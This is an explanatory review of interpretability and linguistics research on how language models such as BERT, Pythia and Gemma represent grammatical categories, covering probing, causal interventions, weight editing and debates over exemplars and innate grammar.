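The opposite can also happen. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) gave Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, written descriptions of small networks of states. Actions A and B start paths through the states that end in different rewards, and the model must answer "A" or "B". It got 60 out of 60 right when the paths were two steps long and 48 out of 60 when they were four.

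Sion then trained a classifier on the hidden state just before the answer to identify, from six candidates, the second state on the path that the model had not chosen. Problems came in related pairs, and the classifier had to be right about both members of a pair to succeed, so random guessing would succeed one time in 36, or 2.8 per cent. On 293 pairs that the model had answered correctly, the classifier succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time. A program that used a few features of the text and the model's answer, but no hidden states, succeeded 19.5 per cent of the time.

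The classifier compared the hidden state with a fixed vector for each candidate's name, and it couldn't reliably identify even some names that the prompt explicitly connected with the chosen action. When Sion replaced the fixed vectors with the names' own hidden states in the prompt, the success rate rose to about 69 per cent. This result was hard to interpret because only two states were two steps from the start, one on each path. A classifier that recognised the one on the chosen path could therefore identify the other by elimination, and a control that did this succeeded 82 per cent of the time.

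A redesigned experiment removed this shortcut. Two states now followed the first state on the unchosen path, and only one led on to a reward. The two problems in a pair differed in which state led to the reward, but the candidates' own hidden states were identical in both problems. The new classifier passed its checks. It identified the first state on the chosen path, out of twelve candidates, 88.6 per cent of the time, and the continuation of that path 75.6 per cent of the time. It identified the continuation of the unchosen path 52.1 per cent of the time, not significantly better than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

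This result makes it unlikely that the hidden state contained a strong signal in a form the classifier could read. The model could still have represented the unchosen path elsewhere or in a different form, because the classifier examined only one layer and the hidden state of one token. Accuracy rose to 70.3 per cent when the sentences that distinguished the two problems came earlier in the prompt, so that the candidates' own hidden states could also reflect the difference. The model also may not have needed information about the unchosen path, since it could have worked backwards from the better reward to the action that leads there.

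Yetman compares classifiers to children on a treasure hunt. If a child can follow the clues, an adult surely can, but an adult may also succeed where a child gets stuck. He thinks that the failure of many different classifiers would be strong but not conclusive evidence that the information is absent. Similarly, if a classifier couldn't distinguish the verb classes of "give" and "walk" at the verb itself, the network might still distinguish them at "to" or "the", where predicting the next word requires the distinction.

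### Reversing the number of a subject

To find out whether a network uses information, researchers change it and predict what will happen. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, did this with BERT and sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy", where BERT fills the blank with "is" or "are". Their method has three steps:

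1. They train a linear classifier to distinguish singular from plural subjects. The classifier's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states.
2. They remove everything along that direction from the states, train another classifier on what remains, and repeat the process until they have up to eight directions.
3. They take a new sentence and measure how far its hidden states extend along each direction. They then subtract a multiple of that amount.

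If λ_j is the distance along direction b_j, the changed state is

new h = h − α × (λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ₈b₈)

When α is 1, the eight components become zero. When α is 2, they change sign, so a component of 3 becomes −3. The largest effects came when α was 5, which turns 3 into −12.

If BERT uses these components to choose the verb, removing them should reduce its accuracy to chance, about 50 per cent, and reversing them should make it choose the wrong verb almost every time. Reversal is the better test, because merely damaging the network might also reduce accuracy to chance but would be unlikely to make BERT choose the wrong verb consistently.

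When Hao and Linzen reversed the components in the hidden states of all the words at layer 8, BERT's accuracy fell from 91.7 per cent to 15.4 per cent. Twenty-five other copies of BERT, trained from different random starting values, gave similar results. To check for side effects, Hao and Linzen made the same change to words other than nouns and verbs, and BERT predicted those words as well as before. Reversing the components along eight random directions instead multiplied its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts words, by an average of 53.

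The location of the information depended on the sentence. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows that the verb should be singular. Changing the state of this word alone, at any point up to layer 6, brought accuracy close to zero. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows that the subject is singular, and changing the state of "author" alone had no effect. In the last layers, the intervention worked only with directions that came from the hidden states at the blank, and it reduced accuracy to 7.6 per cent.

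This is strong evidence that BERT uses the subject's number to choose the verb, at least in sentences with a relative clause between the two. All the test sentences followed one such template. An α of 5 also produces components much larger than any the network would normally have, although smaller values gave the same pattern with weaker effects.

Earlier interventions, including those of Finlayson and colleagues in 2021, had changed agreement only slightly. Hao and Linzen suggest that the behaviour in those experiments depended mainly on other representations, perhaps non-linear ones. But they acknowledge that their method of finding directions can miss a linear encoding that a network uses. A weak effect could therefore mean that the researchers changed the wrong directions.

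### Moving a gap between constructions

A similar method can test whether a network uses the same information in several constructions. In "I know who the man liked", nothing has to follow "liked", because "who" is already its object. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after the verb the gap. "I know that the man liked" has no filler, so the verb needs an object, such as "him". Questions, relative clauses and sentences such as "It was the boy that the man liked" also have fillers and gaps, and many linguists think these constructions share an underlying structure.

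Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, looked for something shared in Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion adjustable values. They took the hidden state s of a word in a sentence with a filler and the state b of the corresponding word in a similar sentence without one. They then changed b along a single direction a, a vector of length one:

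new b = b + (s · a − b · a) × a

This replaces the component of b along a with that of s and leaves the rest of b unchanged. An algorithm adjusted a, but not the network, until this replacement made the model predict a full stop instead of "him" after "I know that the man liked".

The important test was whether the direction also worked on constructions that had played no part in finding it. For example, a direction learned from questions and relative clauses might make the model treat "It was clear that the man liked" as if it had a gap. Boguraev and colleagues measured how much the change raised the probability of the ending that suits a filler. They compared seven constructions with two controls, the first of which was subject–verb agreement. The second contrasted verbs that need an object with verbs that don't, so that either "him" or a full stop was expected but there was no filler.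 A direction that merely made full stops more probable should also have worked in the second control.

The effect was significantly larger on the new constructions than on either control at every tested position in single-clause sentences. This is good evidence that the models use some of the same information in different constructions. Earlier behavioural studies had given mixed results on whether models share knowledge between filler–gap constructions.

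But the shared information was not completely general. The effect was stronger when both fillers were people or both were things, though linguists do not expect that distinction to matter to the structure. Embedded questions and relative clauses showed less transfer than the other constructions, and the mechanism did not seem to carry over between sentences with one clause and sentences with two. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, applied the same method to a model with the GPT-2 small architecture, trained on 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child hears by the age of twelve. They also found signs of a shared mechanism that was sensitive to the particular items.

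### German articles: a rule or memorised pairs?

The table shows the singular forms of the German word for "the", most of which fill more than one cell.

| Case | Masculine | Neuter | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative (subject) | der | das | die |
| Accusative (direct object) | den | das | die |
| Dative (often a recipient) | dem | dem | der |
| Genitive (often a possessor) | des | des | der |

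Drechsel and colleagues tested whether models work out gender and case or memorise which articles go with which contexts. They edited the models to swap articles for a single combination of gender and case. Unlike Hao and Linzen, who changed hidden states, they changed the trained weights, so each edit affected every sentence the model processed.

They reasoned that if a model works out gender and case, an edit should affect only the chosen cell or cells that share its gender or case. If the model has memorised associations with particular articles, an edit that replaces "der" with "die" may spread to any cell that contains "der". In one German version of BERT, an edit aimed at feminine genitives raised the probability of "die" by 1.85 percentage points there, by 1.40 points in feminine datives, and by 0.66 points for masculine subjects, which share neither gender nor case with the target.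 The increase was 0.18 points in text with no articles.

Drechsel and colleagues also compared the 1,000 weights that mattered most to each edit. Among edits that swapped the same two articles, the most similar pair shared 75 to 90 per cent of these weights, averaged over six models. For edits involving different articles, the figure was 39 per cent.

The edits mostly changed probabilities by less than one percentage point, partly because the researchers accepted only edits that barely affected the model's general performance. Some changes followed gender or case, so the models may combine a rule with memorised associations. The largest model, a Llama model with 3.2 billion parameters, did not show one kind of spread, which is a slight reason to doubt that the result holds for larger models.

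A better test would change gender in the hidden states while leaving case alone, since even a model with a rule might use the same weights for every "der". If the model follows a rule that combines gender and case, the same change from masculine to feminine should turn "der" into "die" for subjects, "den" into "die" for direct objects, and "dem" into "der" for datives. A model that had only memorised which contexts go with "der" and which with "die" would be unlikely to get all three right.

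### Several explanations for the same result

An intervention can fail even though the network uses the information that researchers changed, because the same information is also available from another source. Yetman compares this to a house struck by lightning at the same time as a grease fire starts inside. Either would have burned the house down, so preventing one makes no difference. BERT behaved this way when "admires" repeated the information in "author". Researchers can deal with this by changing both sources together, but only if they know where both are.

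A successful intervention can also have more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues argued in 2025 that several mechanisms can fit the same results, and Hao and Linzen's experiment is a simple example. At layer 8, BERT might store that the subject is singular, or it might already store that the verb should be "is". A singular subject always requires "is" in the test sentences, so reversing the stored information would produce the same errors either way.

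To tell these accounts apart, researchers could test whether the intervention also affects something else that depends on the subject's number. They might hide the pronoun in "The author that the teachers admire blamed herself", where the verb has the same form for singular and plural subjects. If the intervention made BERT predict "themselves", it would have changed more than the choice between "is" and "are".

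Another problem is that researchers can make almost any account fit the hidden states if the mapping between them is flexible enough, as Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025. Suppose they claim that a network stores a certain property, and may use any reversible formula, however complicated, to translate hidden states into that property and everything else the states encode. Since different sentences have different states, the formula can assign each state whatever value the account requires. It can also specify which state should result when someone changes that value, and the researchers can choose a state from which the later layers happen to produce the predicted output. The intervention will then succeed because of how they chose the formula, even if the network does not store the property.

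This is much like the problem with powerful probing classifiers, which can learn a category that the network doesn't mark in any simple way. Hao and Linzen limit this problem by using at most eight of BERT's 768 dimensions, and Boguraev and colleagues by using only one direction. Boguraev and colleagues also tested their directions on new constructions, where there would be no reason to expect a formula that merely fitted the original sentences to work. With these restrictions, however, researchers may miss information that the network stores in a more complicated way. They could also run the same search on a network with random weights. If the search succeeded there too, its success on the real network would be poor evidence about what training had taught that network.

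### When does a state count as a representation?

Suppose an intervention succeeds and survives these checks. By Yetman's standard, the state it changed represents a feature if it meets four conditions:

- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system is able to exploit this information.
- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature.
- The state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

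Yetman compares these with three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023. Harding also requires that the state carry information and that the system use it, but she defines use relative to a particular task. Her third criterion, which Yetman rejects, is that the state must be able to misrepresent the feature. He also thinks tying representation to one task makes it less useful, since a map of Toronto should help explain journeys between any two points in the city.

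Hao and Linzen's experiment meets most of these conditions. A linear classifier can distinguish singular from plural subjects, so the hidden states carry information about number. BERT's later layers are far more complex than the classifier, so they should be able to use the same information, and the reversed verbs show that it has a causal role. The evidence for robust behaviour is weaker because the experiment used only one sentence template, but BERT's near-perfect agreement in other tests, even with several distracting nouns, partly makes up for this.

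Harding also suggests checking that, after researchers alter one property, classifiers for other properties give roughly the same answers as before. Hao and Linzen showed that their change did not affect the prediction of words without grammatical number, but they didn't check whether it left other properties of the subject intact, such as whether the subject refers to a person.

The intervention produces something like a misrepresentation, because "author" is singular but BERT continues as if it were plural. A more natural case would be BERT's own mistakes, the 8.3 per cent of sentences where it chose the wrong verb before anyone changed its hidden states. If the hidden states in those sentences tended to have plural values for singular subjects and vice versa, BERT would have made the mistakes because it misrepresented the subject. If the values were correct, the mistakes would come from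 how the later layers used them.

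## Is a word's category stored apart from the word?

Hao and Linzen reversed BERT's encoding of grammatical number for many different subjects by changing its internal representations along the same few directions, so BERT must encode number in a way that is at least partly general. A network could still store most of its information about nouns or dative verbs separately for each word. *Exemplars in Disguise* suggests that the distinction between abstract and item-specific knowledge may be ill-defined for such networks, in which case it would be a mistake to argue over which one they have.

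### One set of connections for rules and words

The simplest way to store knowledge in a network is to give each thing its own unit. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call this a local representation. Such a network might have one unit for "give", another for "sell" and a third for the class of dative verbs, and it would be easy to tell what each unit represented. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns.

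McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, applied this idea to memory. A year later they trained a network to turn English verbs into their past tenses. In a network of this kind, learning "walked" strengthens the connections from the sounds of "walk" to the ending "-ed". "Talk" has most of the same sounds, so the network also becomes more likely to produce "talked", and learning "talked" strengthens many of the same connections again. After enough verbs, the network adds "-ed" to most new ones without being given a rule. The connections that produce "walked" also help produce the regular pattern, so *Exemplars in Disguise* treats class knowledge and word knowledge in such a network as two descriptions of the same weights.

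The argument about verb classes is similar. To learn how people use "give", a learner has to find out that a recipient often comes after "gave it to the". "Give" shares this pattern with "sell", and the pattern distinguishes both verbs from "go". Someone who knew everything about how these three verbs are used would therefore have nothing left to learn about their classes.

This argument is weaker than it seems, because two kinds of information can share the same units and still be easy to separate. Suppose one unit's activity is a word value plus a category value, and another's is the word value minus the category value. Both units carry both kinds of information, but a later layer could easily recover the word value as half the sum of their activities and the category value as half the difference. Finding out whether a network keeps words and categories apart therefore requires examining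 the network itself.

### Ambridge's case against abstractions

Psychologists had already debated this question about children. In *Against stored abstractions*, Ambridge (2019) proposed that children store only examples and handle each new sentence by comparing it with them.

His first reason is that no abstraction separates what people say from what they don't. A rule that allows "John feared Bill" and "John frightened Bill" has to exclude "John laughed Bill", and a rule that produces "netted" has to exclude "setted". Broad categories allow too much, and narrow ones miss what the cases have in common. His other reason is that people are sensitive to particular examples in ways that a category would hide. For instance, they do better with subject–verb–object sentences when the subject is "he" and the object is "it".

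Neither reason shows that people have no abstractions. A learner could have both a rule and a list of exceptions, and evidence that people store examples doesn't show that they store nothing else. Several of the published replies made similar points. Schuler, Kodner and Caplan (2020) accept that brains and machines can store examples but hold that both also form and store abstractions. MacWhinney (2020), in *The role of competition and timeframes*, thinks that stored examples compete with patterns that emerge from them. *What does a radical exemplar view not predict?* points out that some categories are much harder to learn than others from the same number of examples, and that some remain hard after extensive training.

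Experiments on word forms also suggest a mixture of rules and stored instances. Racz et al. (2020) compared a program that learns rules with one that stores instances. Both helped to explain which inflected forms people preferred at the start, but only the program that stores instances could explain how their preferences shifted after exposure to a peer.

In *Abstractions made of exemplars*, Ambridge (2020) largely conceded, agreeing that the choice between the two accounts is "something of a false dichotomy". He now thought that people store the examples they hear and then re-represent them at several levels of abstraction, much as BERT and GPT-3 do. He did not accept that anyone has a determiner category in the traditional sense. He regarded such categories as human-readable approximations of whatever abstractions brains and networks actually form.

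### What counts as an exemplar model?

Kyle Mahowald, George Kachergis and Michael Frank asked Ambridge this question in the title of their reply. As Misra and Kim present the argument, language models fit neither side because their parameters hold a summary of the training examples, not the examples themselves or explicit abstractions.

A very simple network shows why the question is difficult. Take a single layer of connections that all start at zero. Each training example changes the weights by a multiple of its own input pattern, so after training the network's response to a new input x is

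response = sum over all training examples of correction_i × (x_i · x)

where x_i is the input pattern of example i, the dot product measures how similar that pattern is to the new one, and the correction reflects how wrong the network was when it met the example. This is just what an exemplar learner does, since it adds up stored answers weighted by similarity. But the network has kept only the totals, and nobody could work out from them which examples went in. In a deep network, training also changes which inputs count as similar, so the equivalence is less neat.

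This small network is an exemplar model if the term covers anything that generalises by similarity to past examples, but not if the learner must still be able to recover those examples. Jones (2018) describes a similar loss of information in an older technique that compresses a large table of words and the contexts they occurred in. The compression places words from similar contexts close together but discards much of the information needed to reconstruct the original contexts.

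Ambridge and Blything (2024) use the broader definition in *Large language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics*. They call a large language model "an actual instantiation of an exemplar model", but also say that it both stores its input and abstracts across it, so the label doesn't rule out much. Their evidence comes from a version of GPT-3, which they asked to rate sentences such as "Someone laughed the man" and "Someone made the man laugh". The model's preference for one type over the other closely matched people's from verb to verb, with a correlation of 0.92. This supports their view that verbs differ by degrees instead of falling into two distinct groups, but a learner with either kind of memory could produce such ratings.

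More recently, Mahowald and Richard Futrell have argued in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that language models do have the kinds of structure linguists describe. They think the models embed this structure in "a continuous vector geometry", and that it does not always generalise as it would in people. If they are right, researchers should be able to measure how closely a category is tied to particular words.

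### Splitting a hidden state into four parts

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, devised a way to do this. Their team includes both of the people who wrote *Exemplars in Disguise*. They collect a model's hidden states for a word such as "walk", average those from its uses as a noun, and average those from its uses as a verb. They do the same for many other words. They then write each average as

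hidden state = mean + item + class + interaction

The mean is the average of everything. The item part is how far "walk" differs from the mean across both of its uses, and the class part is how far nouns in general differ from the mean. The interaction is what is left, so it is specific to "walk" as a noun.

Suppose that a hidden state is a single number and there are only two words. The hidden state averages 6 for "walk" as a noun, 2 for "walk" as a verb, 3 for "play" as a noun and 1 for "play" as a verb, so the overall mean is 3. "Walk" averages 4 and "play" averages 2, so their item parts, which are their differences from the mean, are +1 and −1. Nouns average 4.5 and verbs 1.5, so their class parts are +1.5 and −1.5.

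| Word and class | Average | Mean + item + class | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "walk", noun | 6 | 3 + 1 + 1.5 = 5.5 | +0.5 |
| "walk", verb | 2 | 3 + 1 − 1.5 = 2.5 | −0.5 |
| "play", noun | 3 | 3 − 1 + 1.5 = 3.5 | −0.5 |
| "play", verb | 1 | 3 − 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 | +0.5 |

The interaction arises because changing from verb to noun adds 4 to "walk" but only 2 to "play". Houghton and colleagues compare the parts by squaring each one and dividing by the sum of the squares. Here the squares are 1 for the item part, 2.25 for the class part and 0.25 for the interaction, which gives shares of 29, 64 and 7 per cent.

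Anyone can split any four numbers this way, so the existence of a class part means little. The evidence is in the sizes of the class part and the interaction. If changing to a noun added 4 to "walk" and took 4 from "play", the class part would be zero and the interaction would account for the whole difference.

Each average comes from a limited number of sentences, so chance features of those sentences would make the interaction look too large. Houghton and colleagues therefore divide the sentences into two halves, separate the hidden states into their parts in each half, and count only what the halves agree on. When they tested the method on artificial hidden states with known parts, it measured a 10 per cent interaction as 10.1 per cent. When there was no interaction, it wrongly reported one about one time in twenty, which is the expected rate of false positives.

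### Six models, two kinds of category

They applied the method to six transformers. Three were Pythia models, which had trained on about 300 billion tokens. The other three, called OPT-BabyLM, had trained repeatedly on 100 million words of text of a kind available to children. One comparison used 78 word forms that occur as both nouns and verbs, and the other used 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. The table shows the shares at the last layer. (The class shares come from the paper's tables, because its main text swaps the ranges for the two comparisons.)

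| Comparison | Models | Item | Class | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun or verb | OPT-BabyLM | 81–84% | 5–7% | 10–13% |
| Noun or verb | Pythia | 66–69% | 8–10% | 23–25% |
| Subject or object | OPT-BabyLM | 89–90% | 4–5% | 5–7% |
| Subject or object | Pythia | 83–84% | 7–8% | 9% |

These are shares of the averages, which leave out most of the variation between sentences. In the full hidden states, 56 to 72 per cent of the variation depended on context, and the class part accounted for only 1 to 3 per cent.

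The item and class parts were almost at right angles. Only 0.3 to 0.7 per cent of the item part lay along the class direction, so a researcher could delete that direction and keep more than 99 per cent of what distinguishes one word from another. But a small overlap is expected in a space with 768 or more dimensions, where nearly everything is almost at right angles to any given direction, and this overlap was 4 to 13 times what chance would produce.

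It is fairer to compare the two kinds of variation along the class direction itself. In the largest OPT-BabyLM model, the item part has a share of 0.843, but only 0.0035 of that lies along the class direction, so its share there is 0.003. The class part has a share of 0.049, about seventeen times as much. In the other models, the ratio ranges from about 10 to 23. Along this direction, a word's average position therefore depends far more on its category than on which word it is. These figures are strong evidence against the claim that networks have nothing that marks a category in the same way for many words.

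The interaction did not separate as cleanly. Between 7 and 24 per cent of it lay in the space that the item and class parts occupy, 3.5 to 11 times the chance level. It was almost absent before the first layer and generally grew towards the last.

### What 94 per cent accuracy means

Houghton and colleagues then removed the class direction and trained a classifier on what remained, one word at a time. For example, the classifier had to distinguish noun uses of "walk" from verb uses. In the largest Pythia model, average accuracy was 94 per cent for nouns and verbs, and 84 per cent for subjects and objects. In the largest OPT-BabyLM model, the averages were 90 and 80 per cent. When they shuffled the labels within each word, a check related to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent.

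They conclude correctly that the interaction contains class information, but this follows almost directly from how they define the interaction. With two classes, the interaction of "walk" as a noun is always the opposite of its interaction as a verb, like the +0.5 and −0.5 above. If the interaction is not zero, the two uses must differ, and a classifier trained on "walk" alone only has to find that difference. The high accuracy also shows that the difference is large compared with the variation between sentences. It doesn't show that "walk" and "play" have anything further in common as nouns, because each word had its own classifier.

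The difference may come from meaning rather than grammar. A play at the theatre and playing in the garden are different activities, whereas going for a walk and walking are much the same. Any such difference in meaning between a word's noun and verb uses would add to the interaction. This might explain why the interaction was larger for nouns and verbs than for subjects and objects, since "dog" means the same thing as a subject and as an object. Houghton and colleagues suggest instead that part of speech is more closely tied to individual words than grammatical role is. Comparing words whose noun and verb uses are similar in meaning with words whose uses differ more would help decide between these explanations.

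They did rule out one simple alternative, that the interaction is just left over from the different words that come before "walk" as a noun and "walk" as a verb. They trained a program on other words to predict each hidden state from the one before it, and its predictions accounted for only 8 to 21 per cent of the interaction at the last layer.

### An interaction that nobody planted

Does the interaction show that the network has stored "walk" as a noun separately? Theorists such as Joan Bybee and Adele Goldberg have argued that people store frequent phrases whole, even perfectly regular ones. To see what makes a network do something similar, Houghton and colleagues built artificial languages with 60 words and four classes. In some of them, the effects of word and class on the next token's score added up, with no extra effect from any particular combination of the two.

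Small networks trained on these additive languages often developed an interaction anyway. The interaction's measured share was reliably above zero in 45 per cent of runs, compared with about 5 per cent expected from false alarms. The share was tiny, with a median of 0.56 per cent in the widest networks.

The cause is a common step called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a unit receives 2 for "walk" and 0 for "play", plus 1 for a noun or −1 for a verb. The sums for "walk" are 3 as a noun and 1 as a verb, and the sums for "play" are 1 and −1. ReLU turns the −1 into 0. The noun and verb uses then differ by 2 for "walk" but by only 1 for "play", so there is an interaction even though the inputs were only added together. Networks without this step can't produce an interaction from additive inputs.

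So an interaction can appear without any word-specific memory. Frequency cannot explain it here, because every word in these languages occurred equally often in every class. The shares in the six transformers were roughly ten to forty times as large, too large to attribute to the same small effect. But transformers have many more non-additive steps, and nobody has yet trained one on an additive language to see how large an interaction it develops. Measuring a transformer with random weights would be an even easier check.

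Comparing the models gives another reason not to equate the interaction with stored examples. The largest OPT-BabyLM model has about nine parameters for every token in its training text, so its size does not prevent it from storing the text. The Pythia models have at least 200 tokens of training text for every parameter, which is too much to store in full, yet their interaction for nouns and verbs was about twice as large. This is only suggestive, because the two families differ in other ways too. Pythia was trained on far more occurrences of each word, which may have let it learn more about how "walk" behaves as a noun without storing the sentences it learned this from.

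### A matter of degree

The shares also show how much of the change is the same for every word when a word such as "walk" changes from a verb to a noun. The class part is the common change, and the interaction is the part that varies from word to word. In the toy example, the common part is 2.25 out of 2.5, or 90 per cent of the squared difference. In the largest Pythia model, it is 0.084 out of 0.330, or about 25 per cent. Across the six models, it ranges from 25 to 41 per cent for nouns and verbs, and from 37 to 52 per cent for subjects and objects.

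These figures show that the distinction between category and word is meaningful, but only as a matter of degree. If it were ill-defined, the models could not differ in how general their categories are. Still, no model came close to the traditional picture, in which a word's entry and its part of speech are two separate facts. The sample probably makes the categories look less general than they are for most words, because it includes only words that are common in both classes. A model has had many more chances to learn the peculiarities of "walk" as a noun than those of a word it has seen twice.

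The figures don't settle the dispute about storage. Ambridge and his critics were arguing about what learners keep in long-term memory, but a network computes its hidden states anew for each sentence. A learner that stored only examples could recall similar nouns when it encountered "walk" and average them, and the result would also have a class part.

Houghton and colleagues also did not change any hidden states, so they have not shown that the network uses these parts to treat "walk" as a noun. Their closest evidence is that the class share for nouns and verbs rises to between 12 and 15 per cent in the next-token scores of all six models. The class part therefore affects the scores, and by more than its size in the hidden state would suggest. But this does not show whether it changes the scores as a change of category should, or what the earlier layers do with it.

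An intervention could test this. Researchers would find the class direction from other words, then move the hidden state of "walk" in "They walk" along that direction from verb to noun. If the model then predicted the words that normally follow "walk" as a noun, the common part would be enough. If it did so only after they also added the interaction for "walk", the model would be relying on what it had learned about that particular word. They could repeat the test with invented words like those Kim and Smolensky taught to BERT, since the model has had almost no chance to learn anything specific to them.

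## Nativist and bottom-up accounts, and what language models add

GPT-2 starts training with random parameter values, so any categories it ends up with must come from its training text and the way it learns. It is less certain where children's categories come from. On nativist accounts, children are born with categories such as noun, or with constraints that lead them to such categories, while on bottom-up accounts they build categories from experience with particular words and sentences.

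Whether a category is innate is a separate question from whether it appears before detailed knowledge of single words. Jian and Manning call GPT-2 abstraction-first, but they think it learned its abstractions from text. Conversely, a child born with a noun category would still have to find out which words are nouns, and might do so slowly enough to seem to learn one word at a time. The order in which GPT-2 learns, which is disputed, therefore can't show whether children's categories are innate.

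Language models appear to have learned a good deal of grammar without innate knowledge of language, although nativists have long argued that nobody could learn a grammar without it. Much of the recent debate about this appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints commentaries alongside its articles. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, argue that the models do not replace linguistic theory but should change how linguists think about learning. Twenty-five commentaries followed, some from enthusiasts and some from critics who consider language models useless for linguistics.

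### Where categories could come from

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky proposed that children are born with a specification of what a grammar can look like and a way of choosing between grammars that fit the sentences they have heard equally well. In *Language Learnability and Language Development* (1984), Pinker pointed out that a child born with a noun category still doesn't know which of the sounds around it are nouns. He suggested that children begin by assuming that words for people and things are nouns and that words for actions are verbs. Once they know where nouns go in a sentence, they can classify words such as "idea" by their position.

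Some of the best evidence for an innate contribution comes from deaf children who grow up without a sign language and invent gestures to communicate with their hearing families. As McDermott-Hinman and Feiman explain in their commentary, these gesture systems distinguish parts of speech and mark grammatical subjects, while the families' own gestures do so much less or not at all. Children at a school for the deaf in Nicaragua created a new sign language, and each generation of pupils added structure it had not learned from the one before. Children evidently contribute something of their own, which could be innate grammar or a way of thinking about objects and actions that shapes their signs.

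Bottom-up accounts need to show that grammatical categories can be found in what children hear. Redington, Chater and Finch (1998), in *Distributional Information*, took the 1,000 most common words in a large collection of conversations with children and grouped them by the words that occurred next to them. The groups corresponded well to nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. Mintz (2003) used a simpler cue in *Frequent Frames as a Cue for Grammatical Categories in Child Directed Speech*. He collected pairs of words that often occur with one word between them, such as "you ___ it", and found that the words in the middle nearly always belonged to the same category. But verbs from different frames form separate groups, which a child would still have to merge. Both studies show that this information is available to children, but they don't show that children use it.

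Usage-based accounts, developed mainly by Michael Tomasello, add that children learn language by working out what people are trying to communicate. In *First Verbs* (1992), a diary study of his daughter's speech, he found that she used some verbs in only one simple pattern, such as "cut ___", while she used others, such as "draw", in several. He concluded that she had no general verb category yet and was learning how to use each verb separately. This evidence has the same weakness as low determiner overlap, since a child who knows a general rule may still have had few occasions to use "cut" in other ways.

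On intermediate views, children have innate constraints but no innate grammatical categories. Wilcox and Newport compare this to how ducklings become attached to their mother. Once a duckling can walk, it follows moving objects, and it becomes more attached to duck-like ones and to those that take effort to follow. Later it starts to fear anything new and stops forming attachments. In normal surroundings, these tendencies reliably attach it to its mother, even though it has no innate picture of a duck. Grammatical categories might similarly result from limited memory, a preference for simple patterns and an interest in what other people mean.

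### The poverty of the stimulus

The best-known argument for innate knowledge of language is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, illustrate it with the sentence "The boy who is singing can dance". The corresponding question is "Can the boy who is singing dance?" A child who simply moved the first auxiliary verb to the front would say "Is the boy who singing can dance?", but children do not seem to consider this rule seriously. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

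1. English-speaking children learn to move the auxiliary of the main clause, which requires them to know how the sentence divides into phrases.
2. Most questions that children hear, such as "Can the boy dance?", fit both rules. The questions that would rule out the simpler one are absent or too rare.
3. A learner with no innate preference for rules about phrases would need to hear those questions in order to choose correctly.
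4. Children therefore have such an innate preference.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is about a kind of rule, not about grammatical categories. A child might be born preferring rules about phrases and still have to learn what an auxiliary or a noun is.

In its strong form, the argument is that a learner without innate grammar could not learn a language's grammar from any amount of ordinary text. Futrell and Mahowald give an example from Everaert and colleagues, who claimed in 2015 that statistical methods could not distinguish "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" without the right formal structures built in. In its developmental form, the argument is only that what a child hears in a few years is not enough.

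Everyone in this debate agrees that a learner needs some bias, because countless rules fit any set of sentences and the learner must have some way of preferring one to another. Futrell and Mahowald compare asking how much someone could learn from data alone to asking how close a runner can get to the finish without saying where the race starts. The dispute is about whether the necessary bias is specific to language.

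Large neural networks can represent absurd rules, but training tends to lead them to simple ones. As researchers make a network larger, its errors on new data usually fall at first, then rise as it starts to fit chance patterns in the training data. If they keep enlarging it until it could memorise all its training data, the errors often fall again. Such results have undermined the assumption, which used to seem obvious, that a learner must be unable to consider most rules because it would otherwise memorise the examples or settle on something bizarre. A child might similarly be able to represent "move the first auxiliary" and still be unlikely to adopt it.

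### What a successful model refutes

A language model that learns the right rule counts against premise 3, the claim that a learner without innate grammatical preferences would need the missing sentences. It doesn't affect the claims about what children know or hear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* describes such successes as possibility proofs, which show that some learner can acquire the knowledge from the data, but not that children acquire it that way.

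The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers control the training text, as Misra and Mahowald did when they removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days". In 2025 Ahuja and colleagues trained models on English-like text in which the verb always came directly after its subject. This text fits equally well with a rule that the verb agrees with its subject and a rule that it agrees with the nearest noun before it. In tests on sentences like "The key to the cabinets is on the table", the models favoured agreement with the subject, although the training text never separated a verb from its subject.

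Ahuja and colleagues also returned to a 2018 experiment in which networks trained to turn statements into questions learned the wrong rule, based on word order. With the same training data but a different and more realistic training task, their models learned the rule based on phrases. The difference came from something about the training task, not from the data alone or an innate grammar.

For the rules that researchers have tested, these results refute the strong form of the argument. The developmental form is harder to refute, because the model must also learn from roughly what a child hears and have no other advantage that makes up for the missing sentences.

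Ambridge goes further in his commentary and concludes that language models prove a learner can acquire grammar without abstract rules and categories. They do prove that a learner can start without categories, but it may still form them as it learns. Ambridge allows that models may do this in a "distributed, emergent sense". The class directions that Houghton and colleagues measured in hidden states seem to be categories of this kind, although they account for only part of what happens when a word changes from verb to noun.

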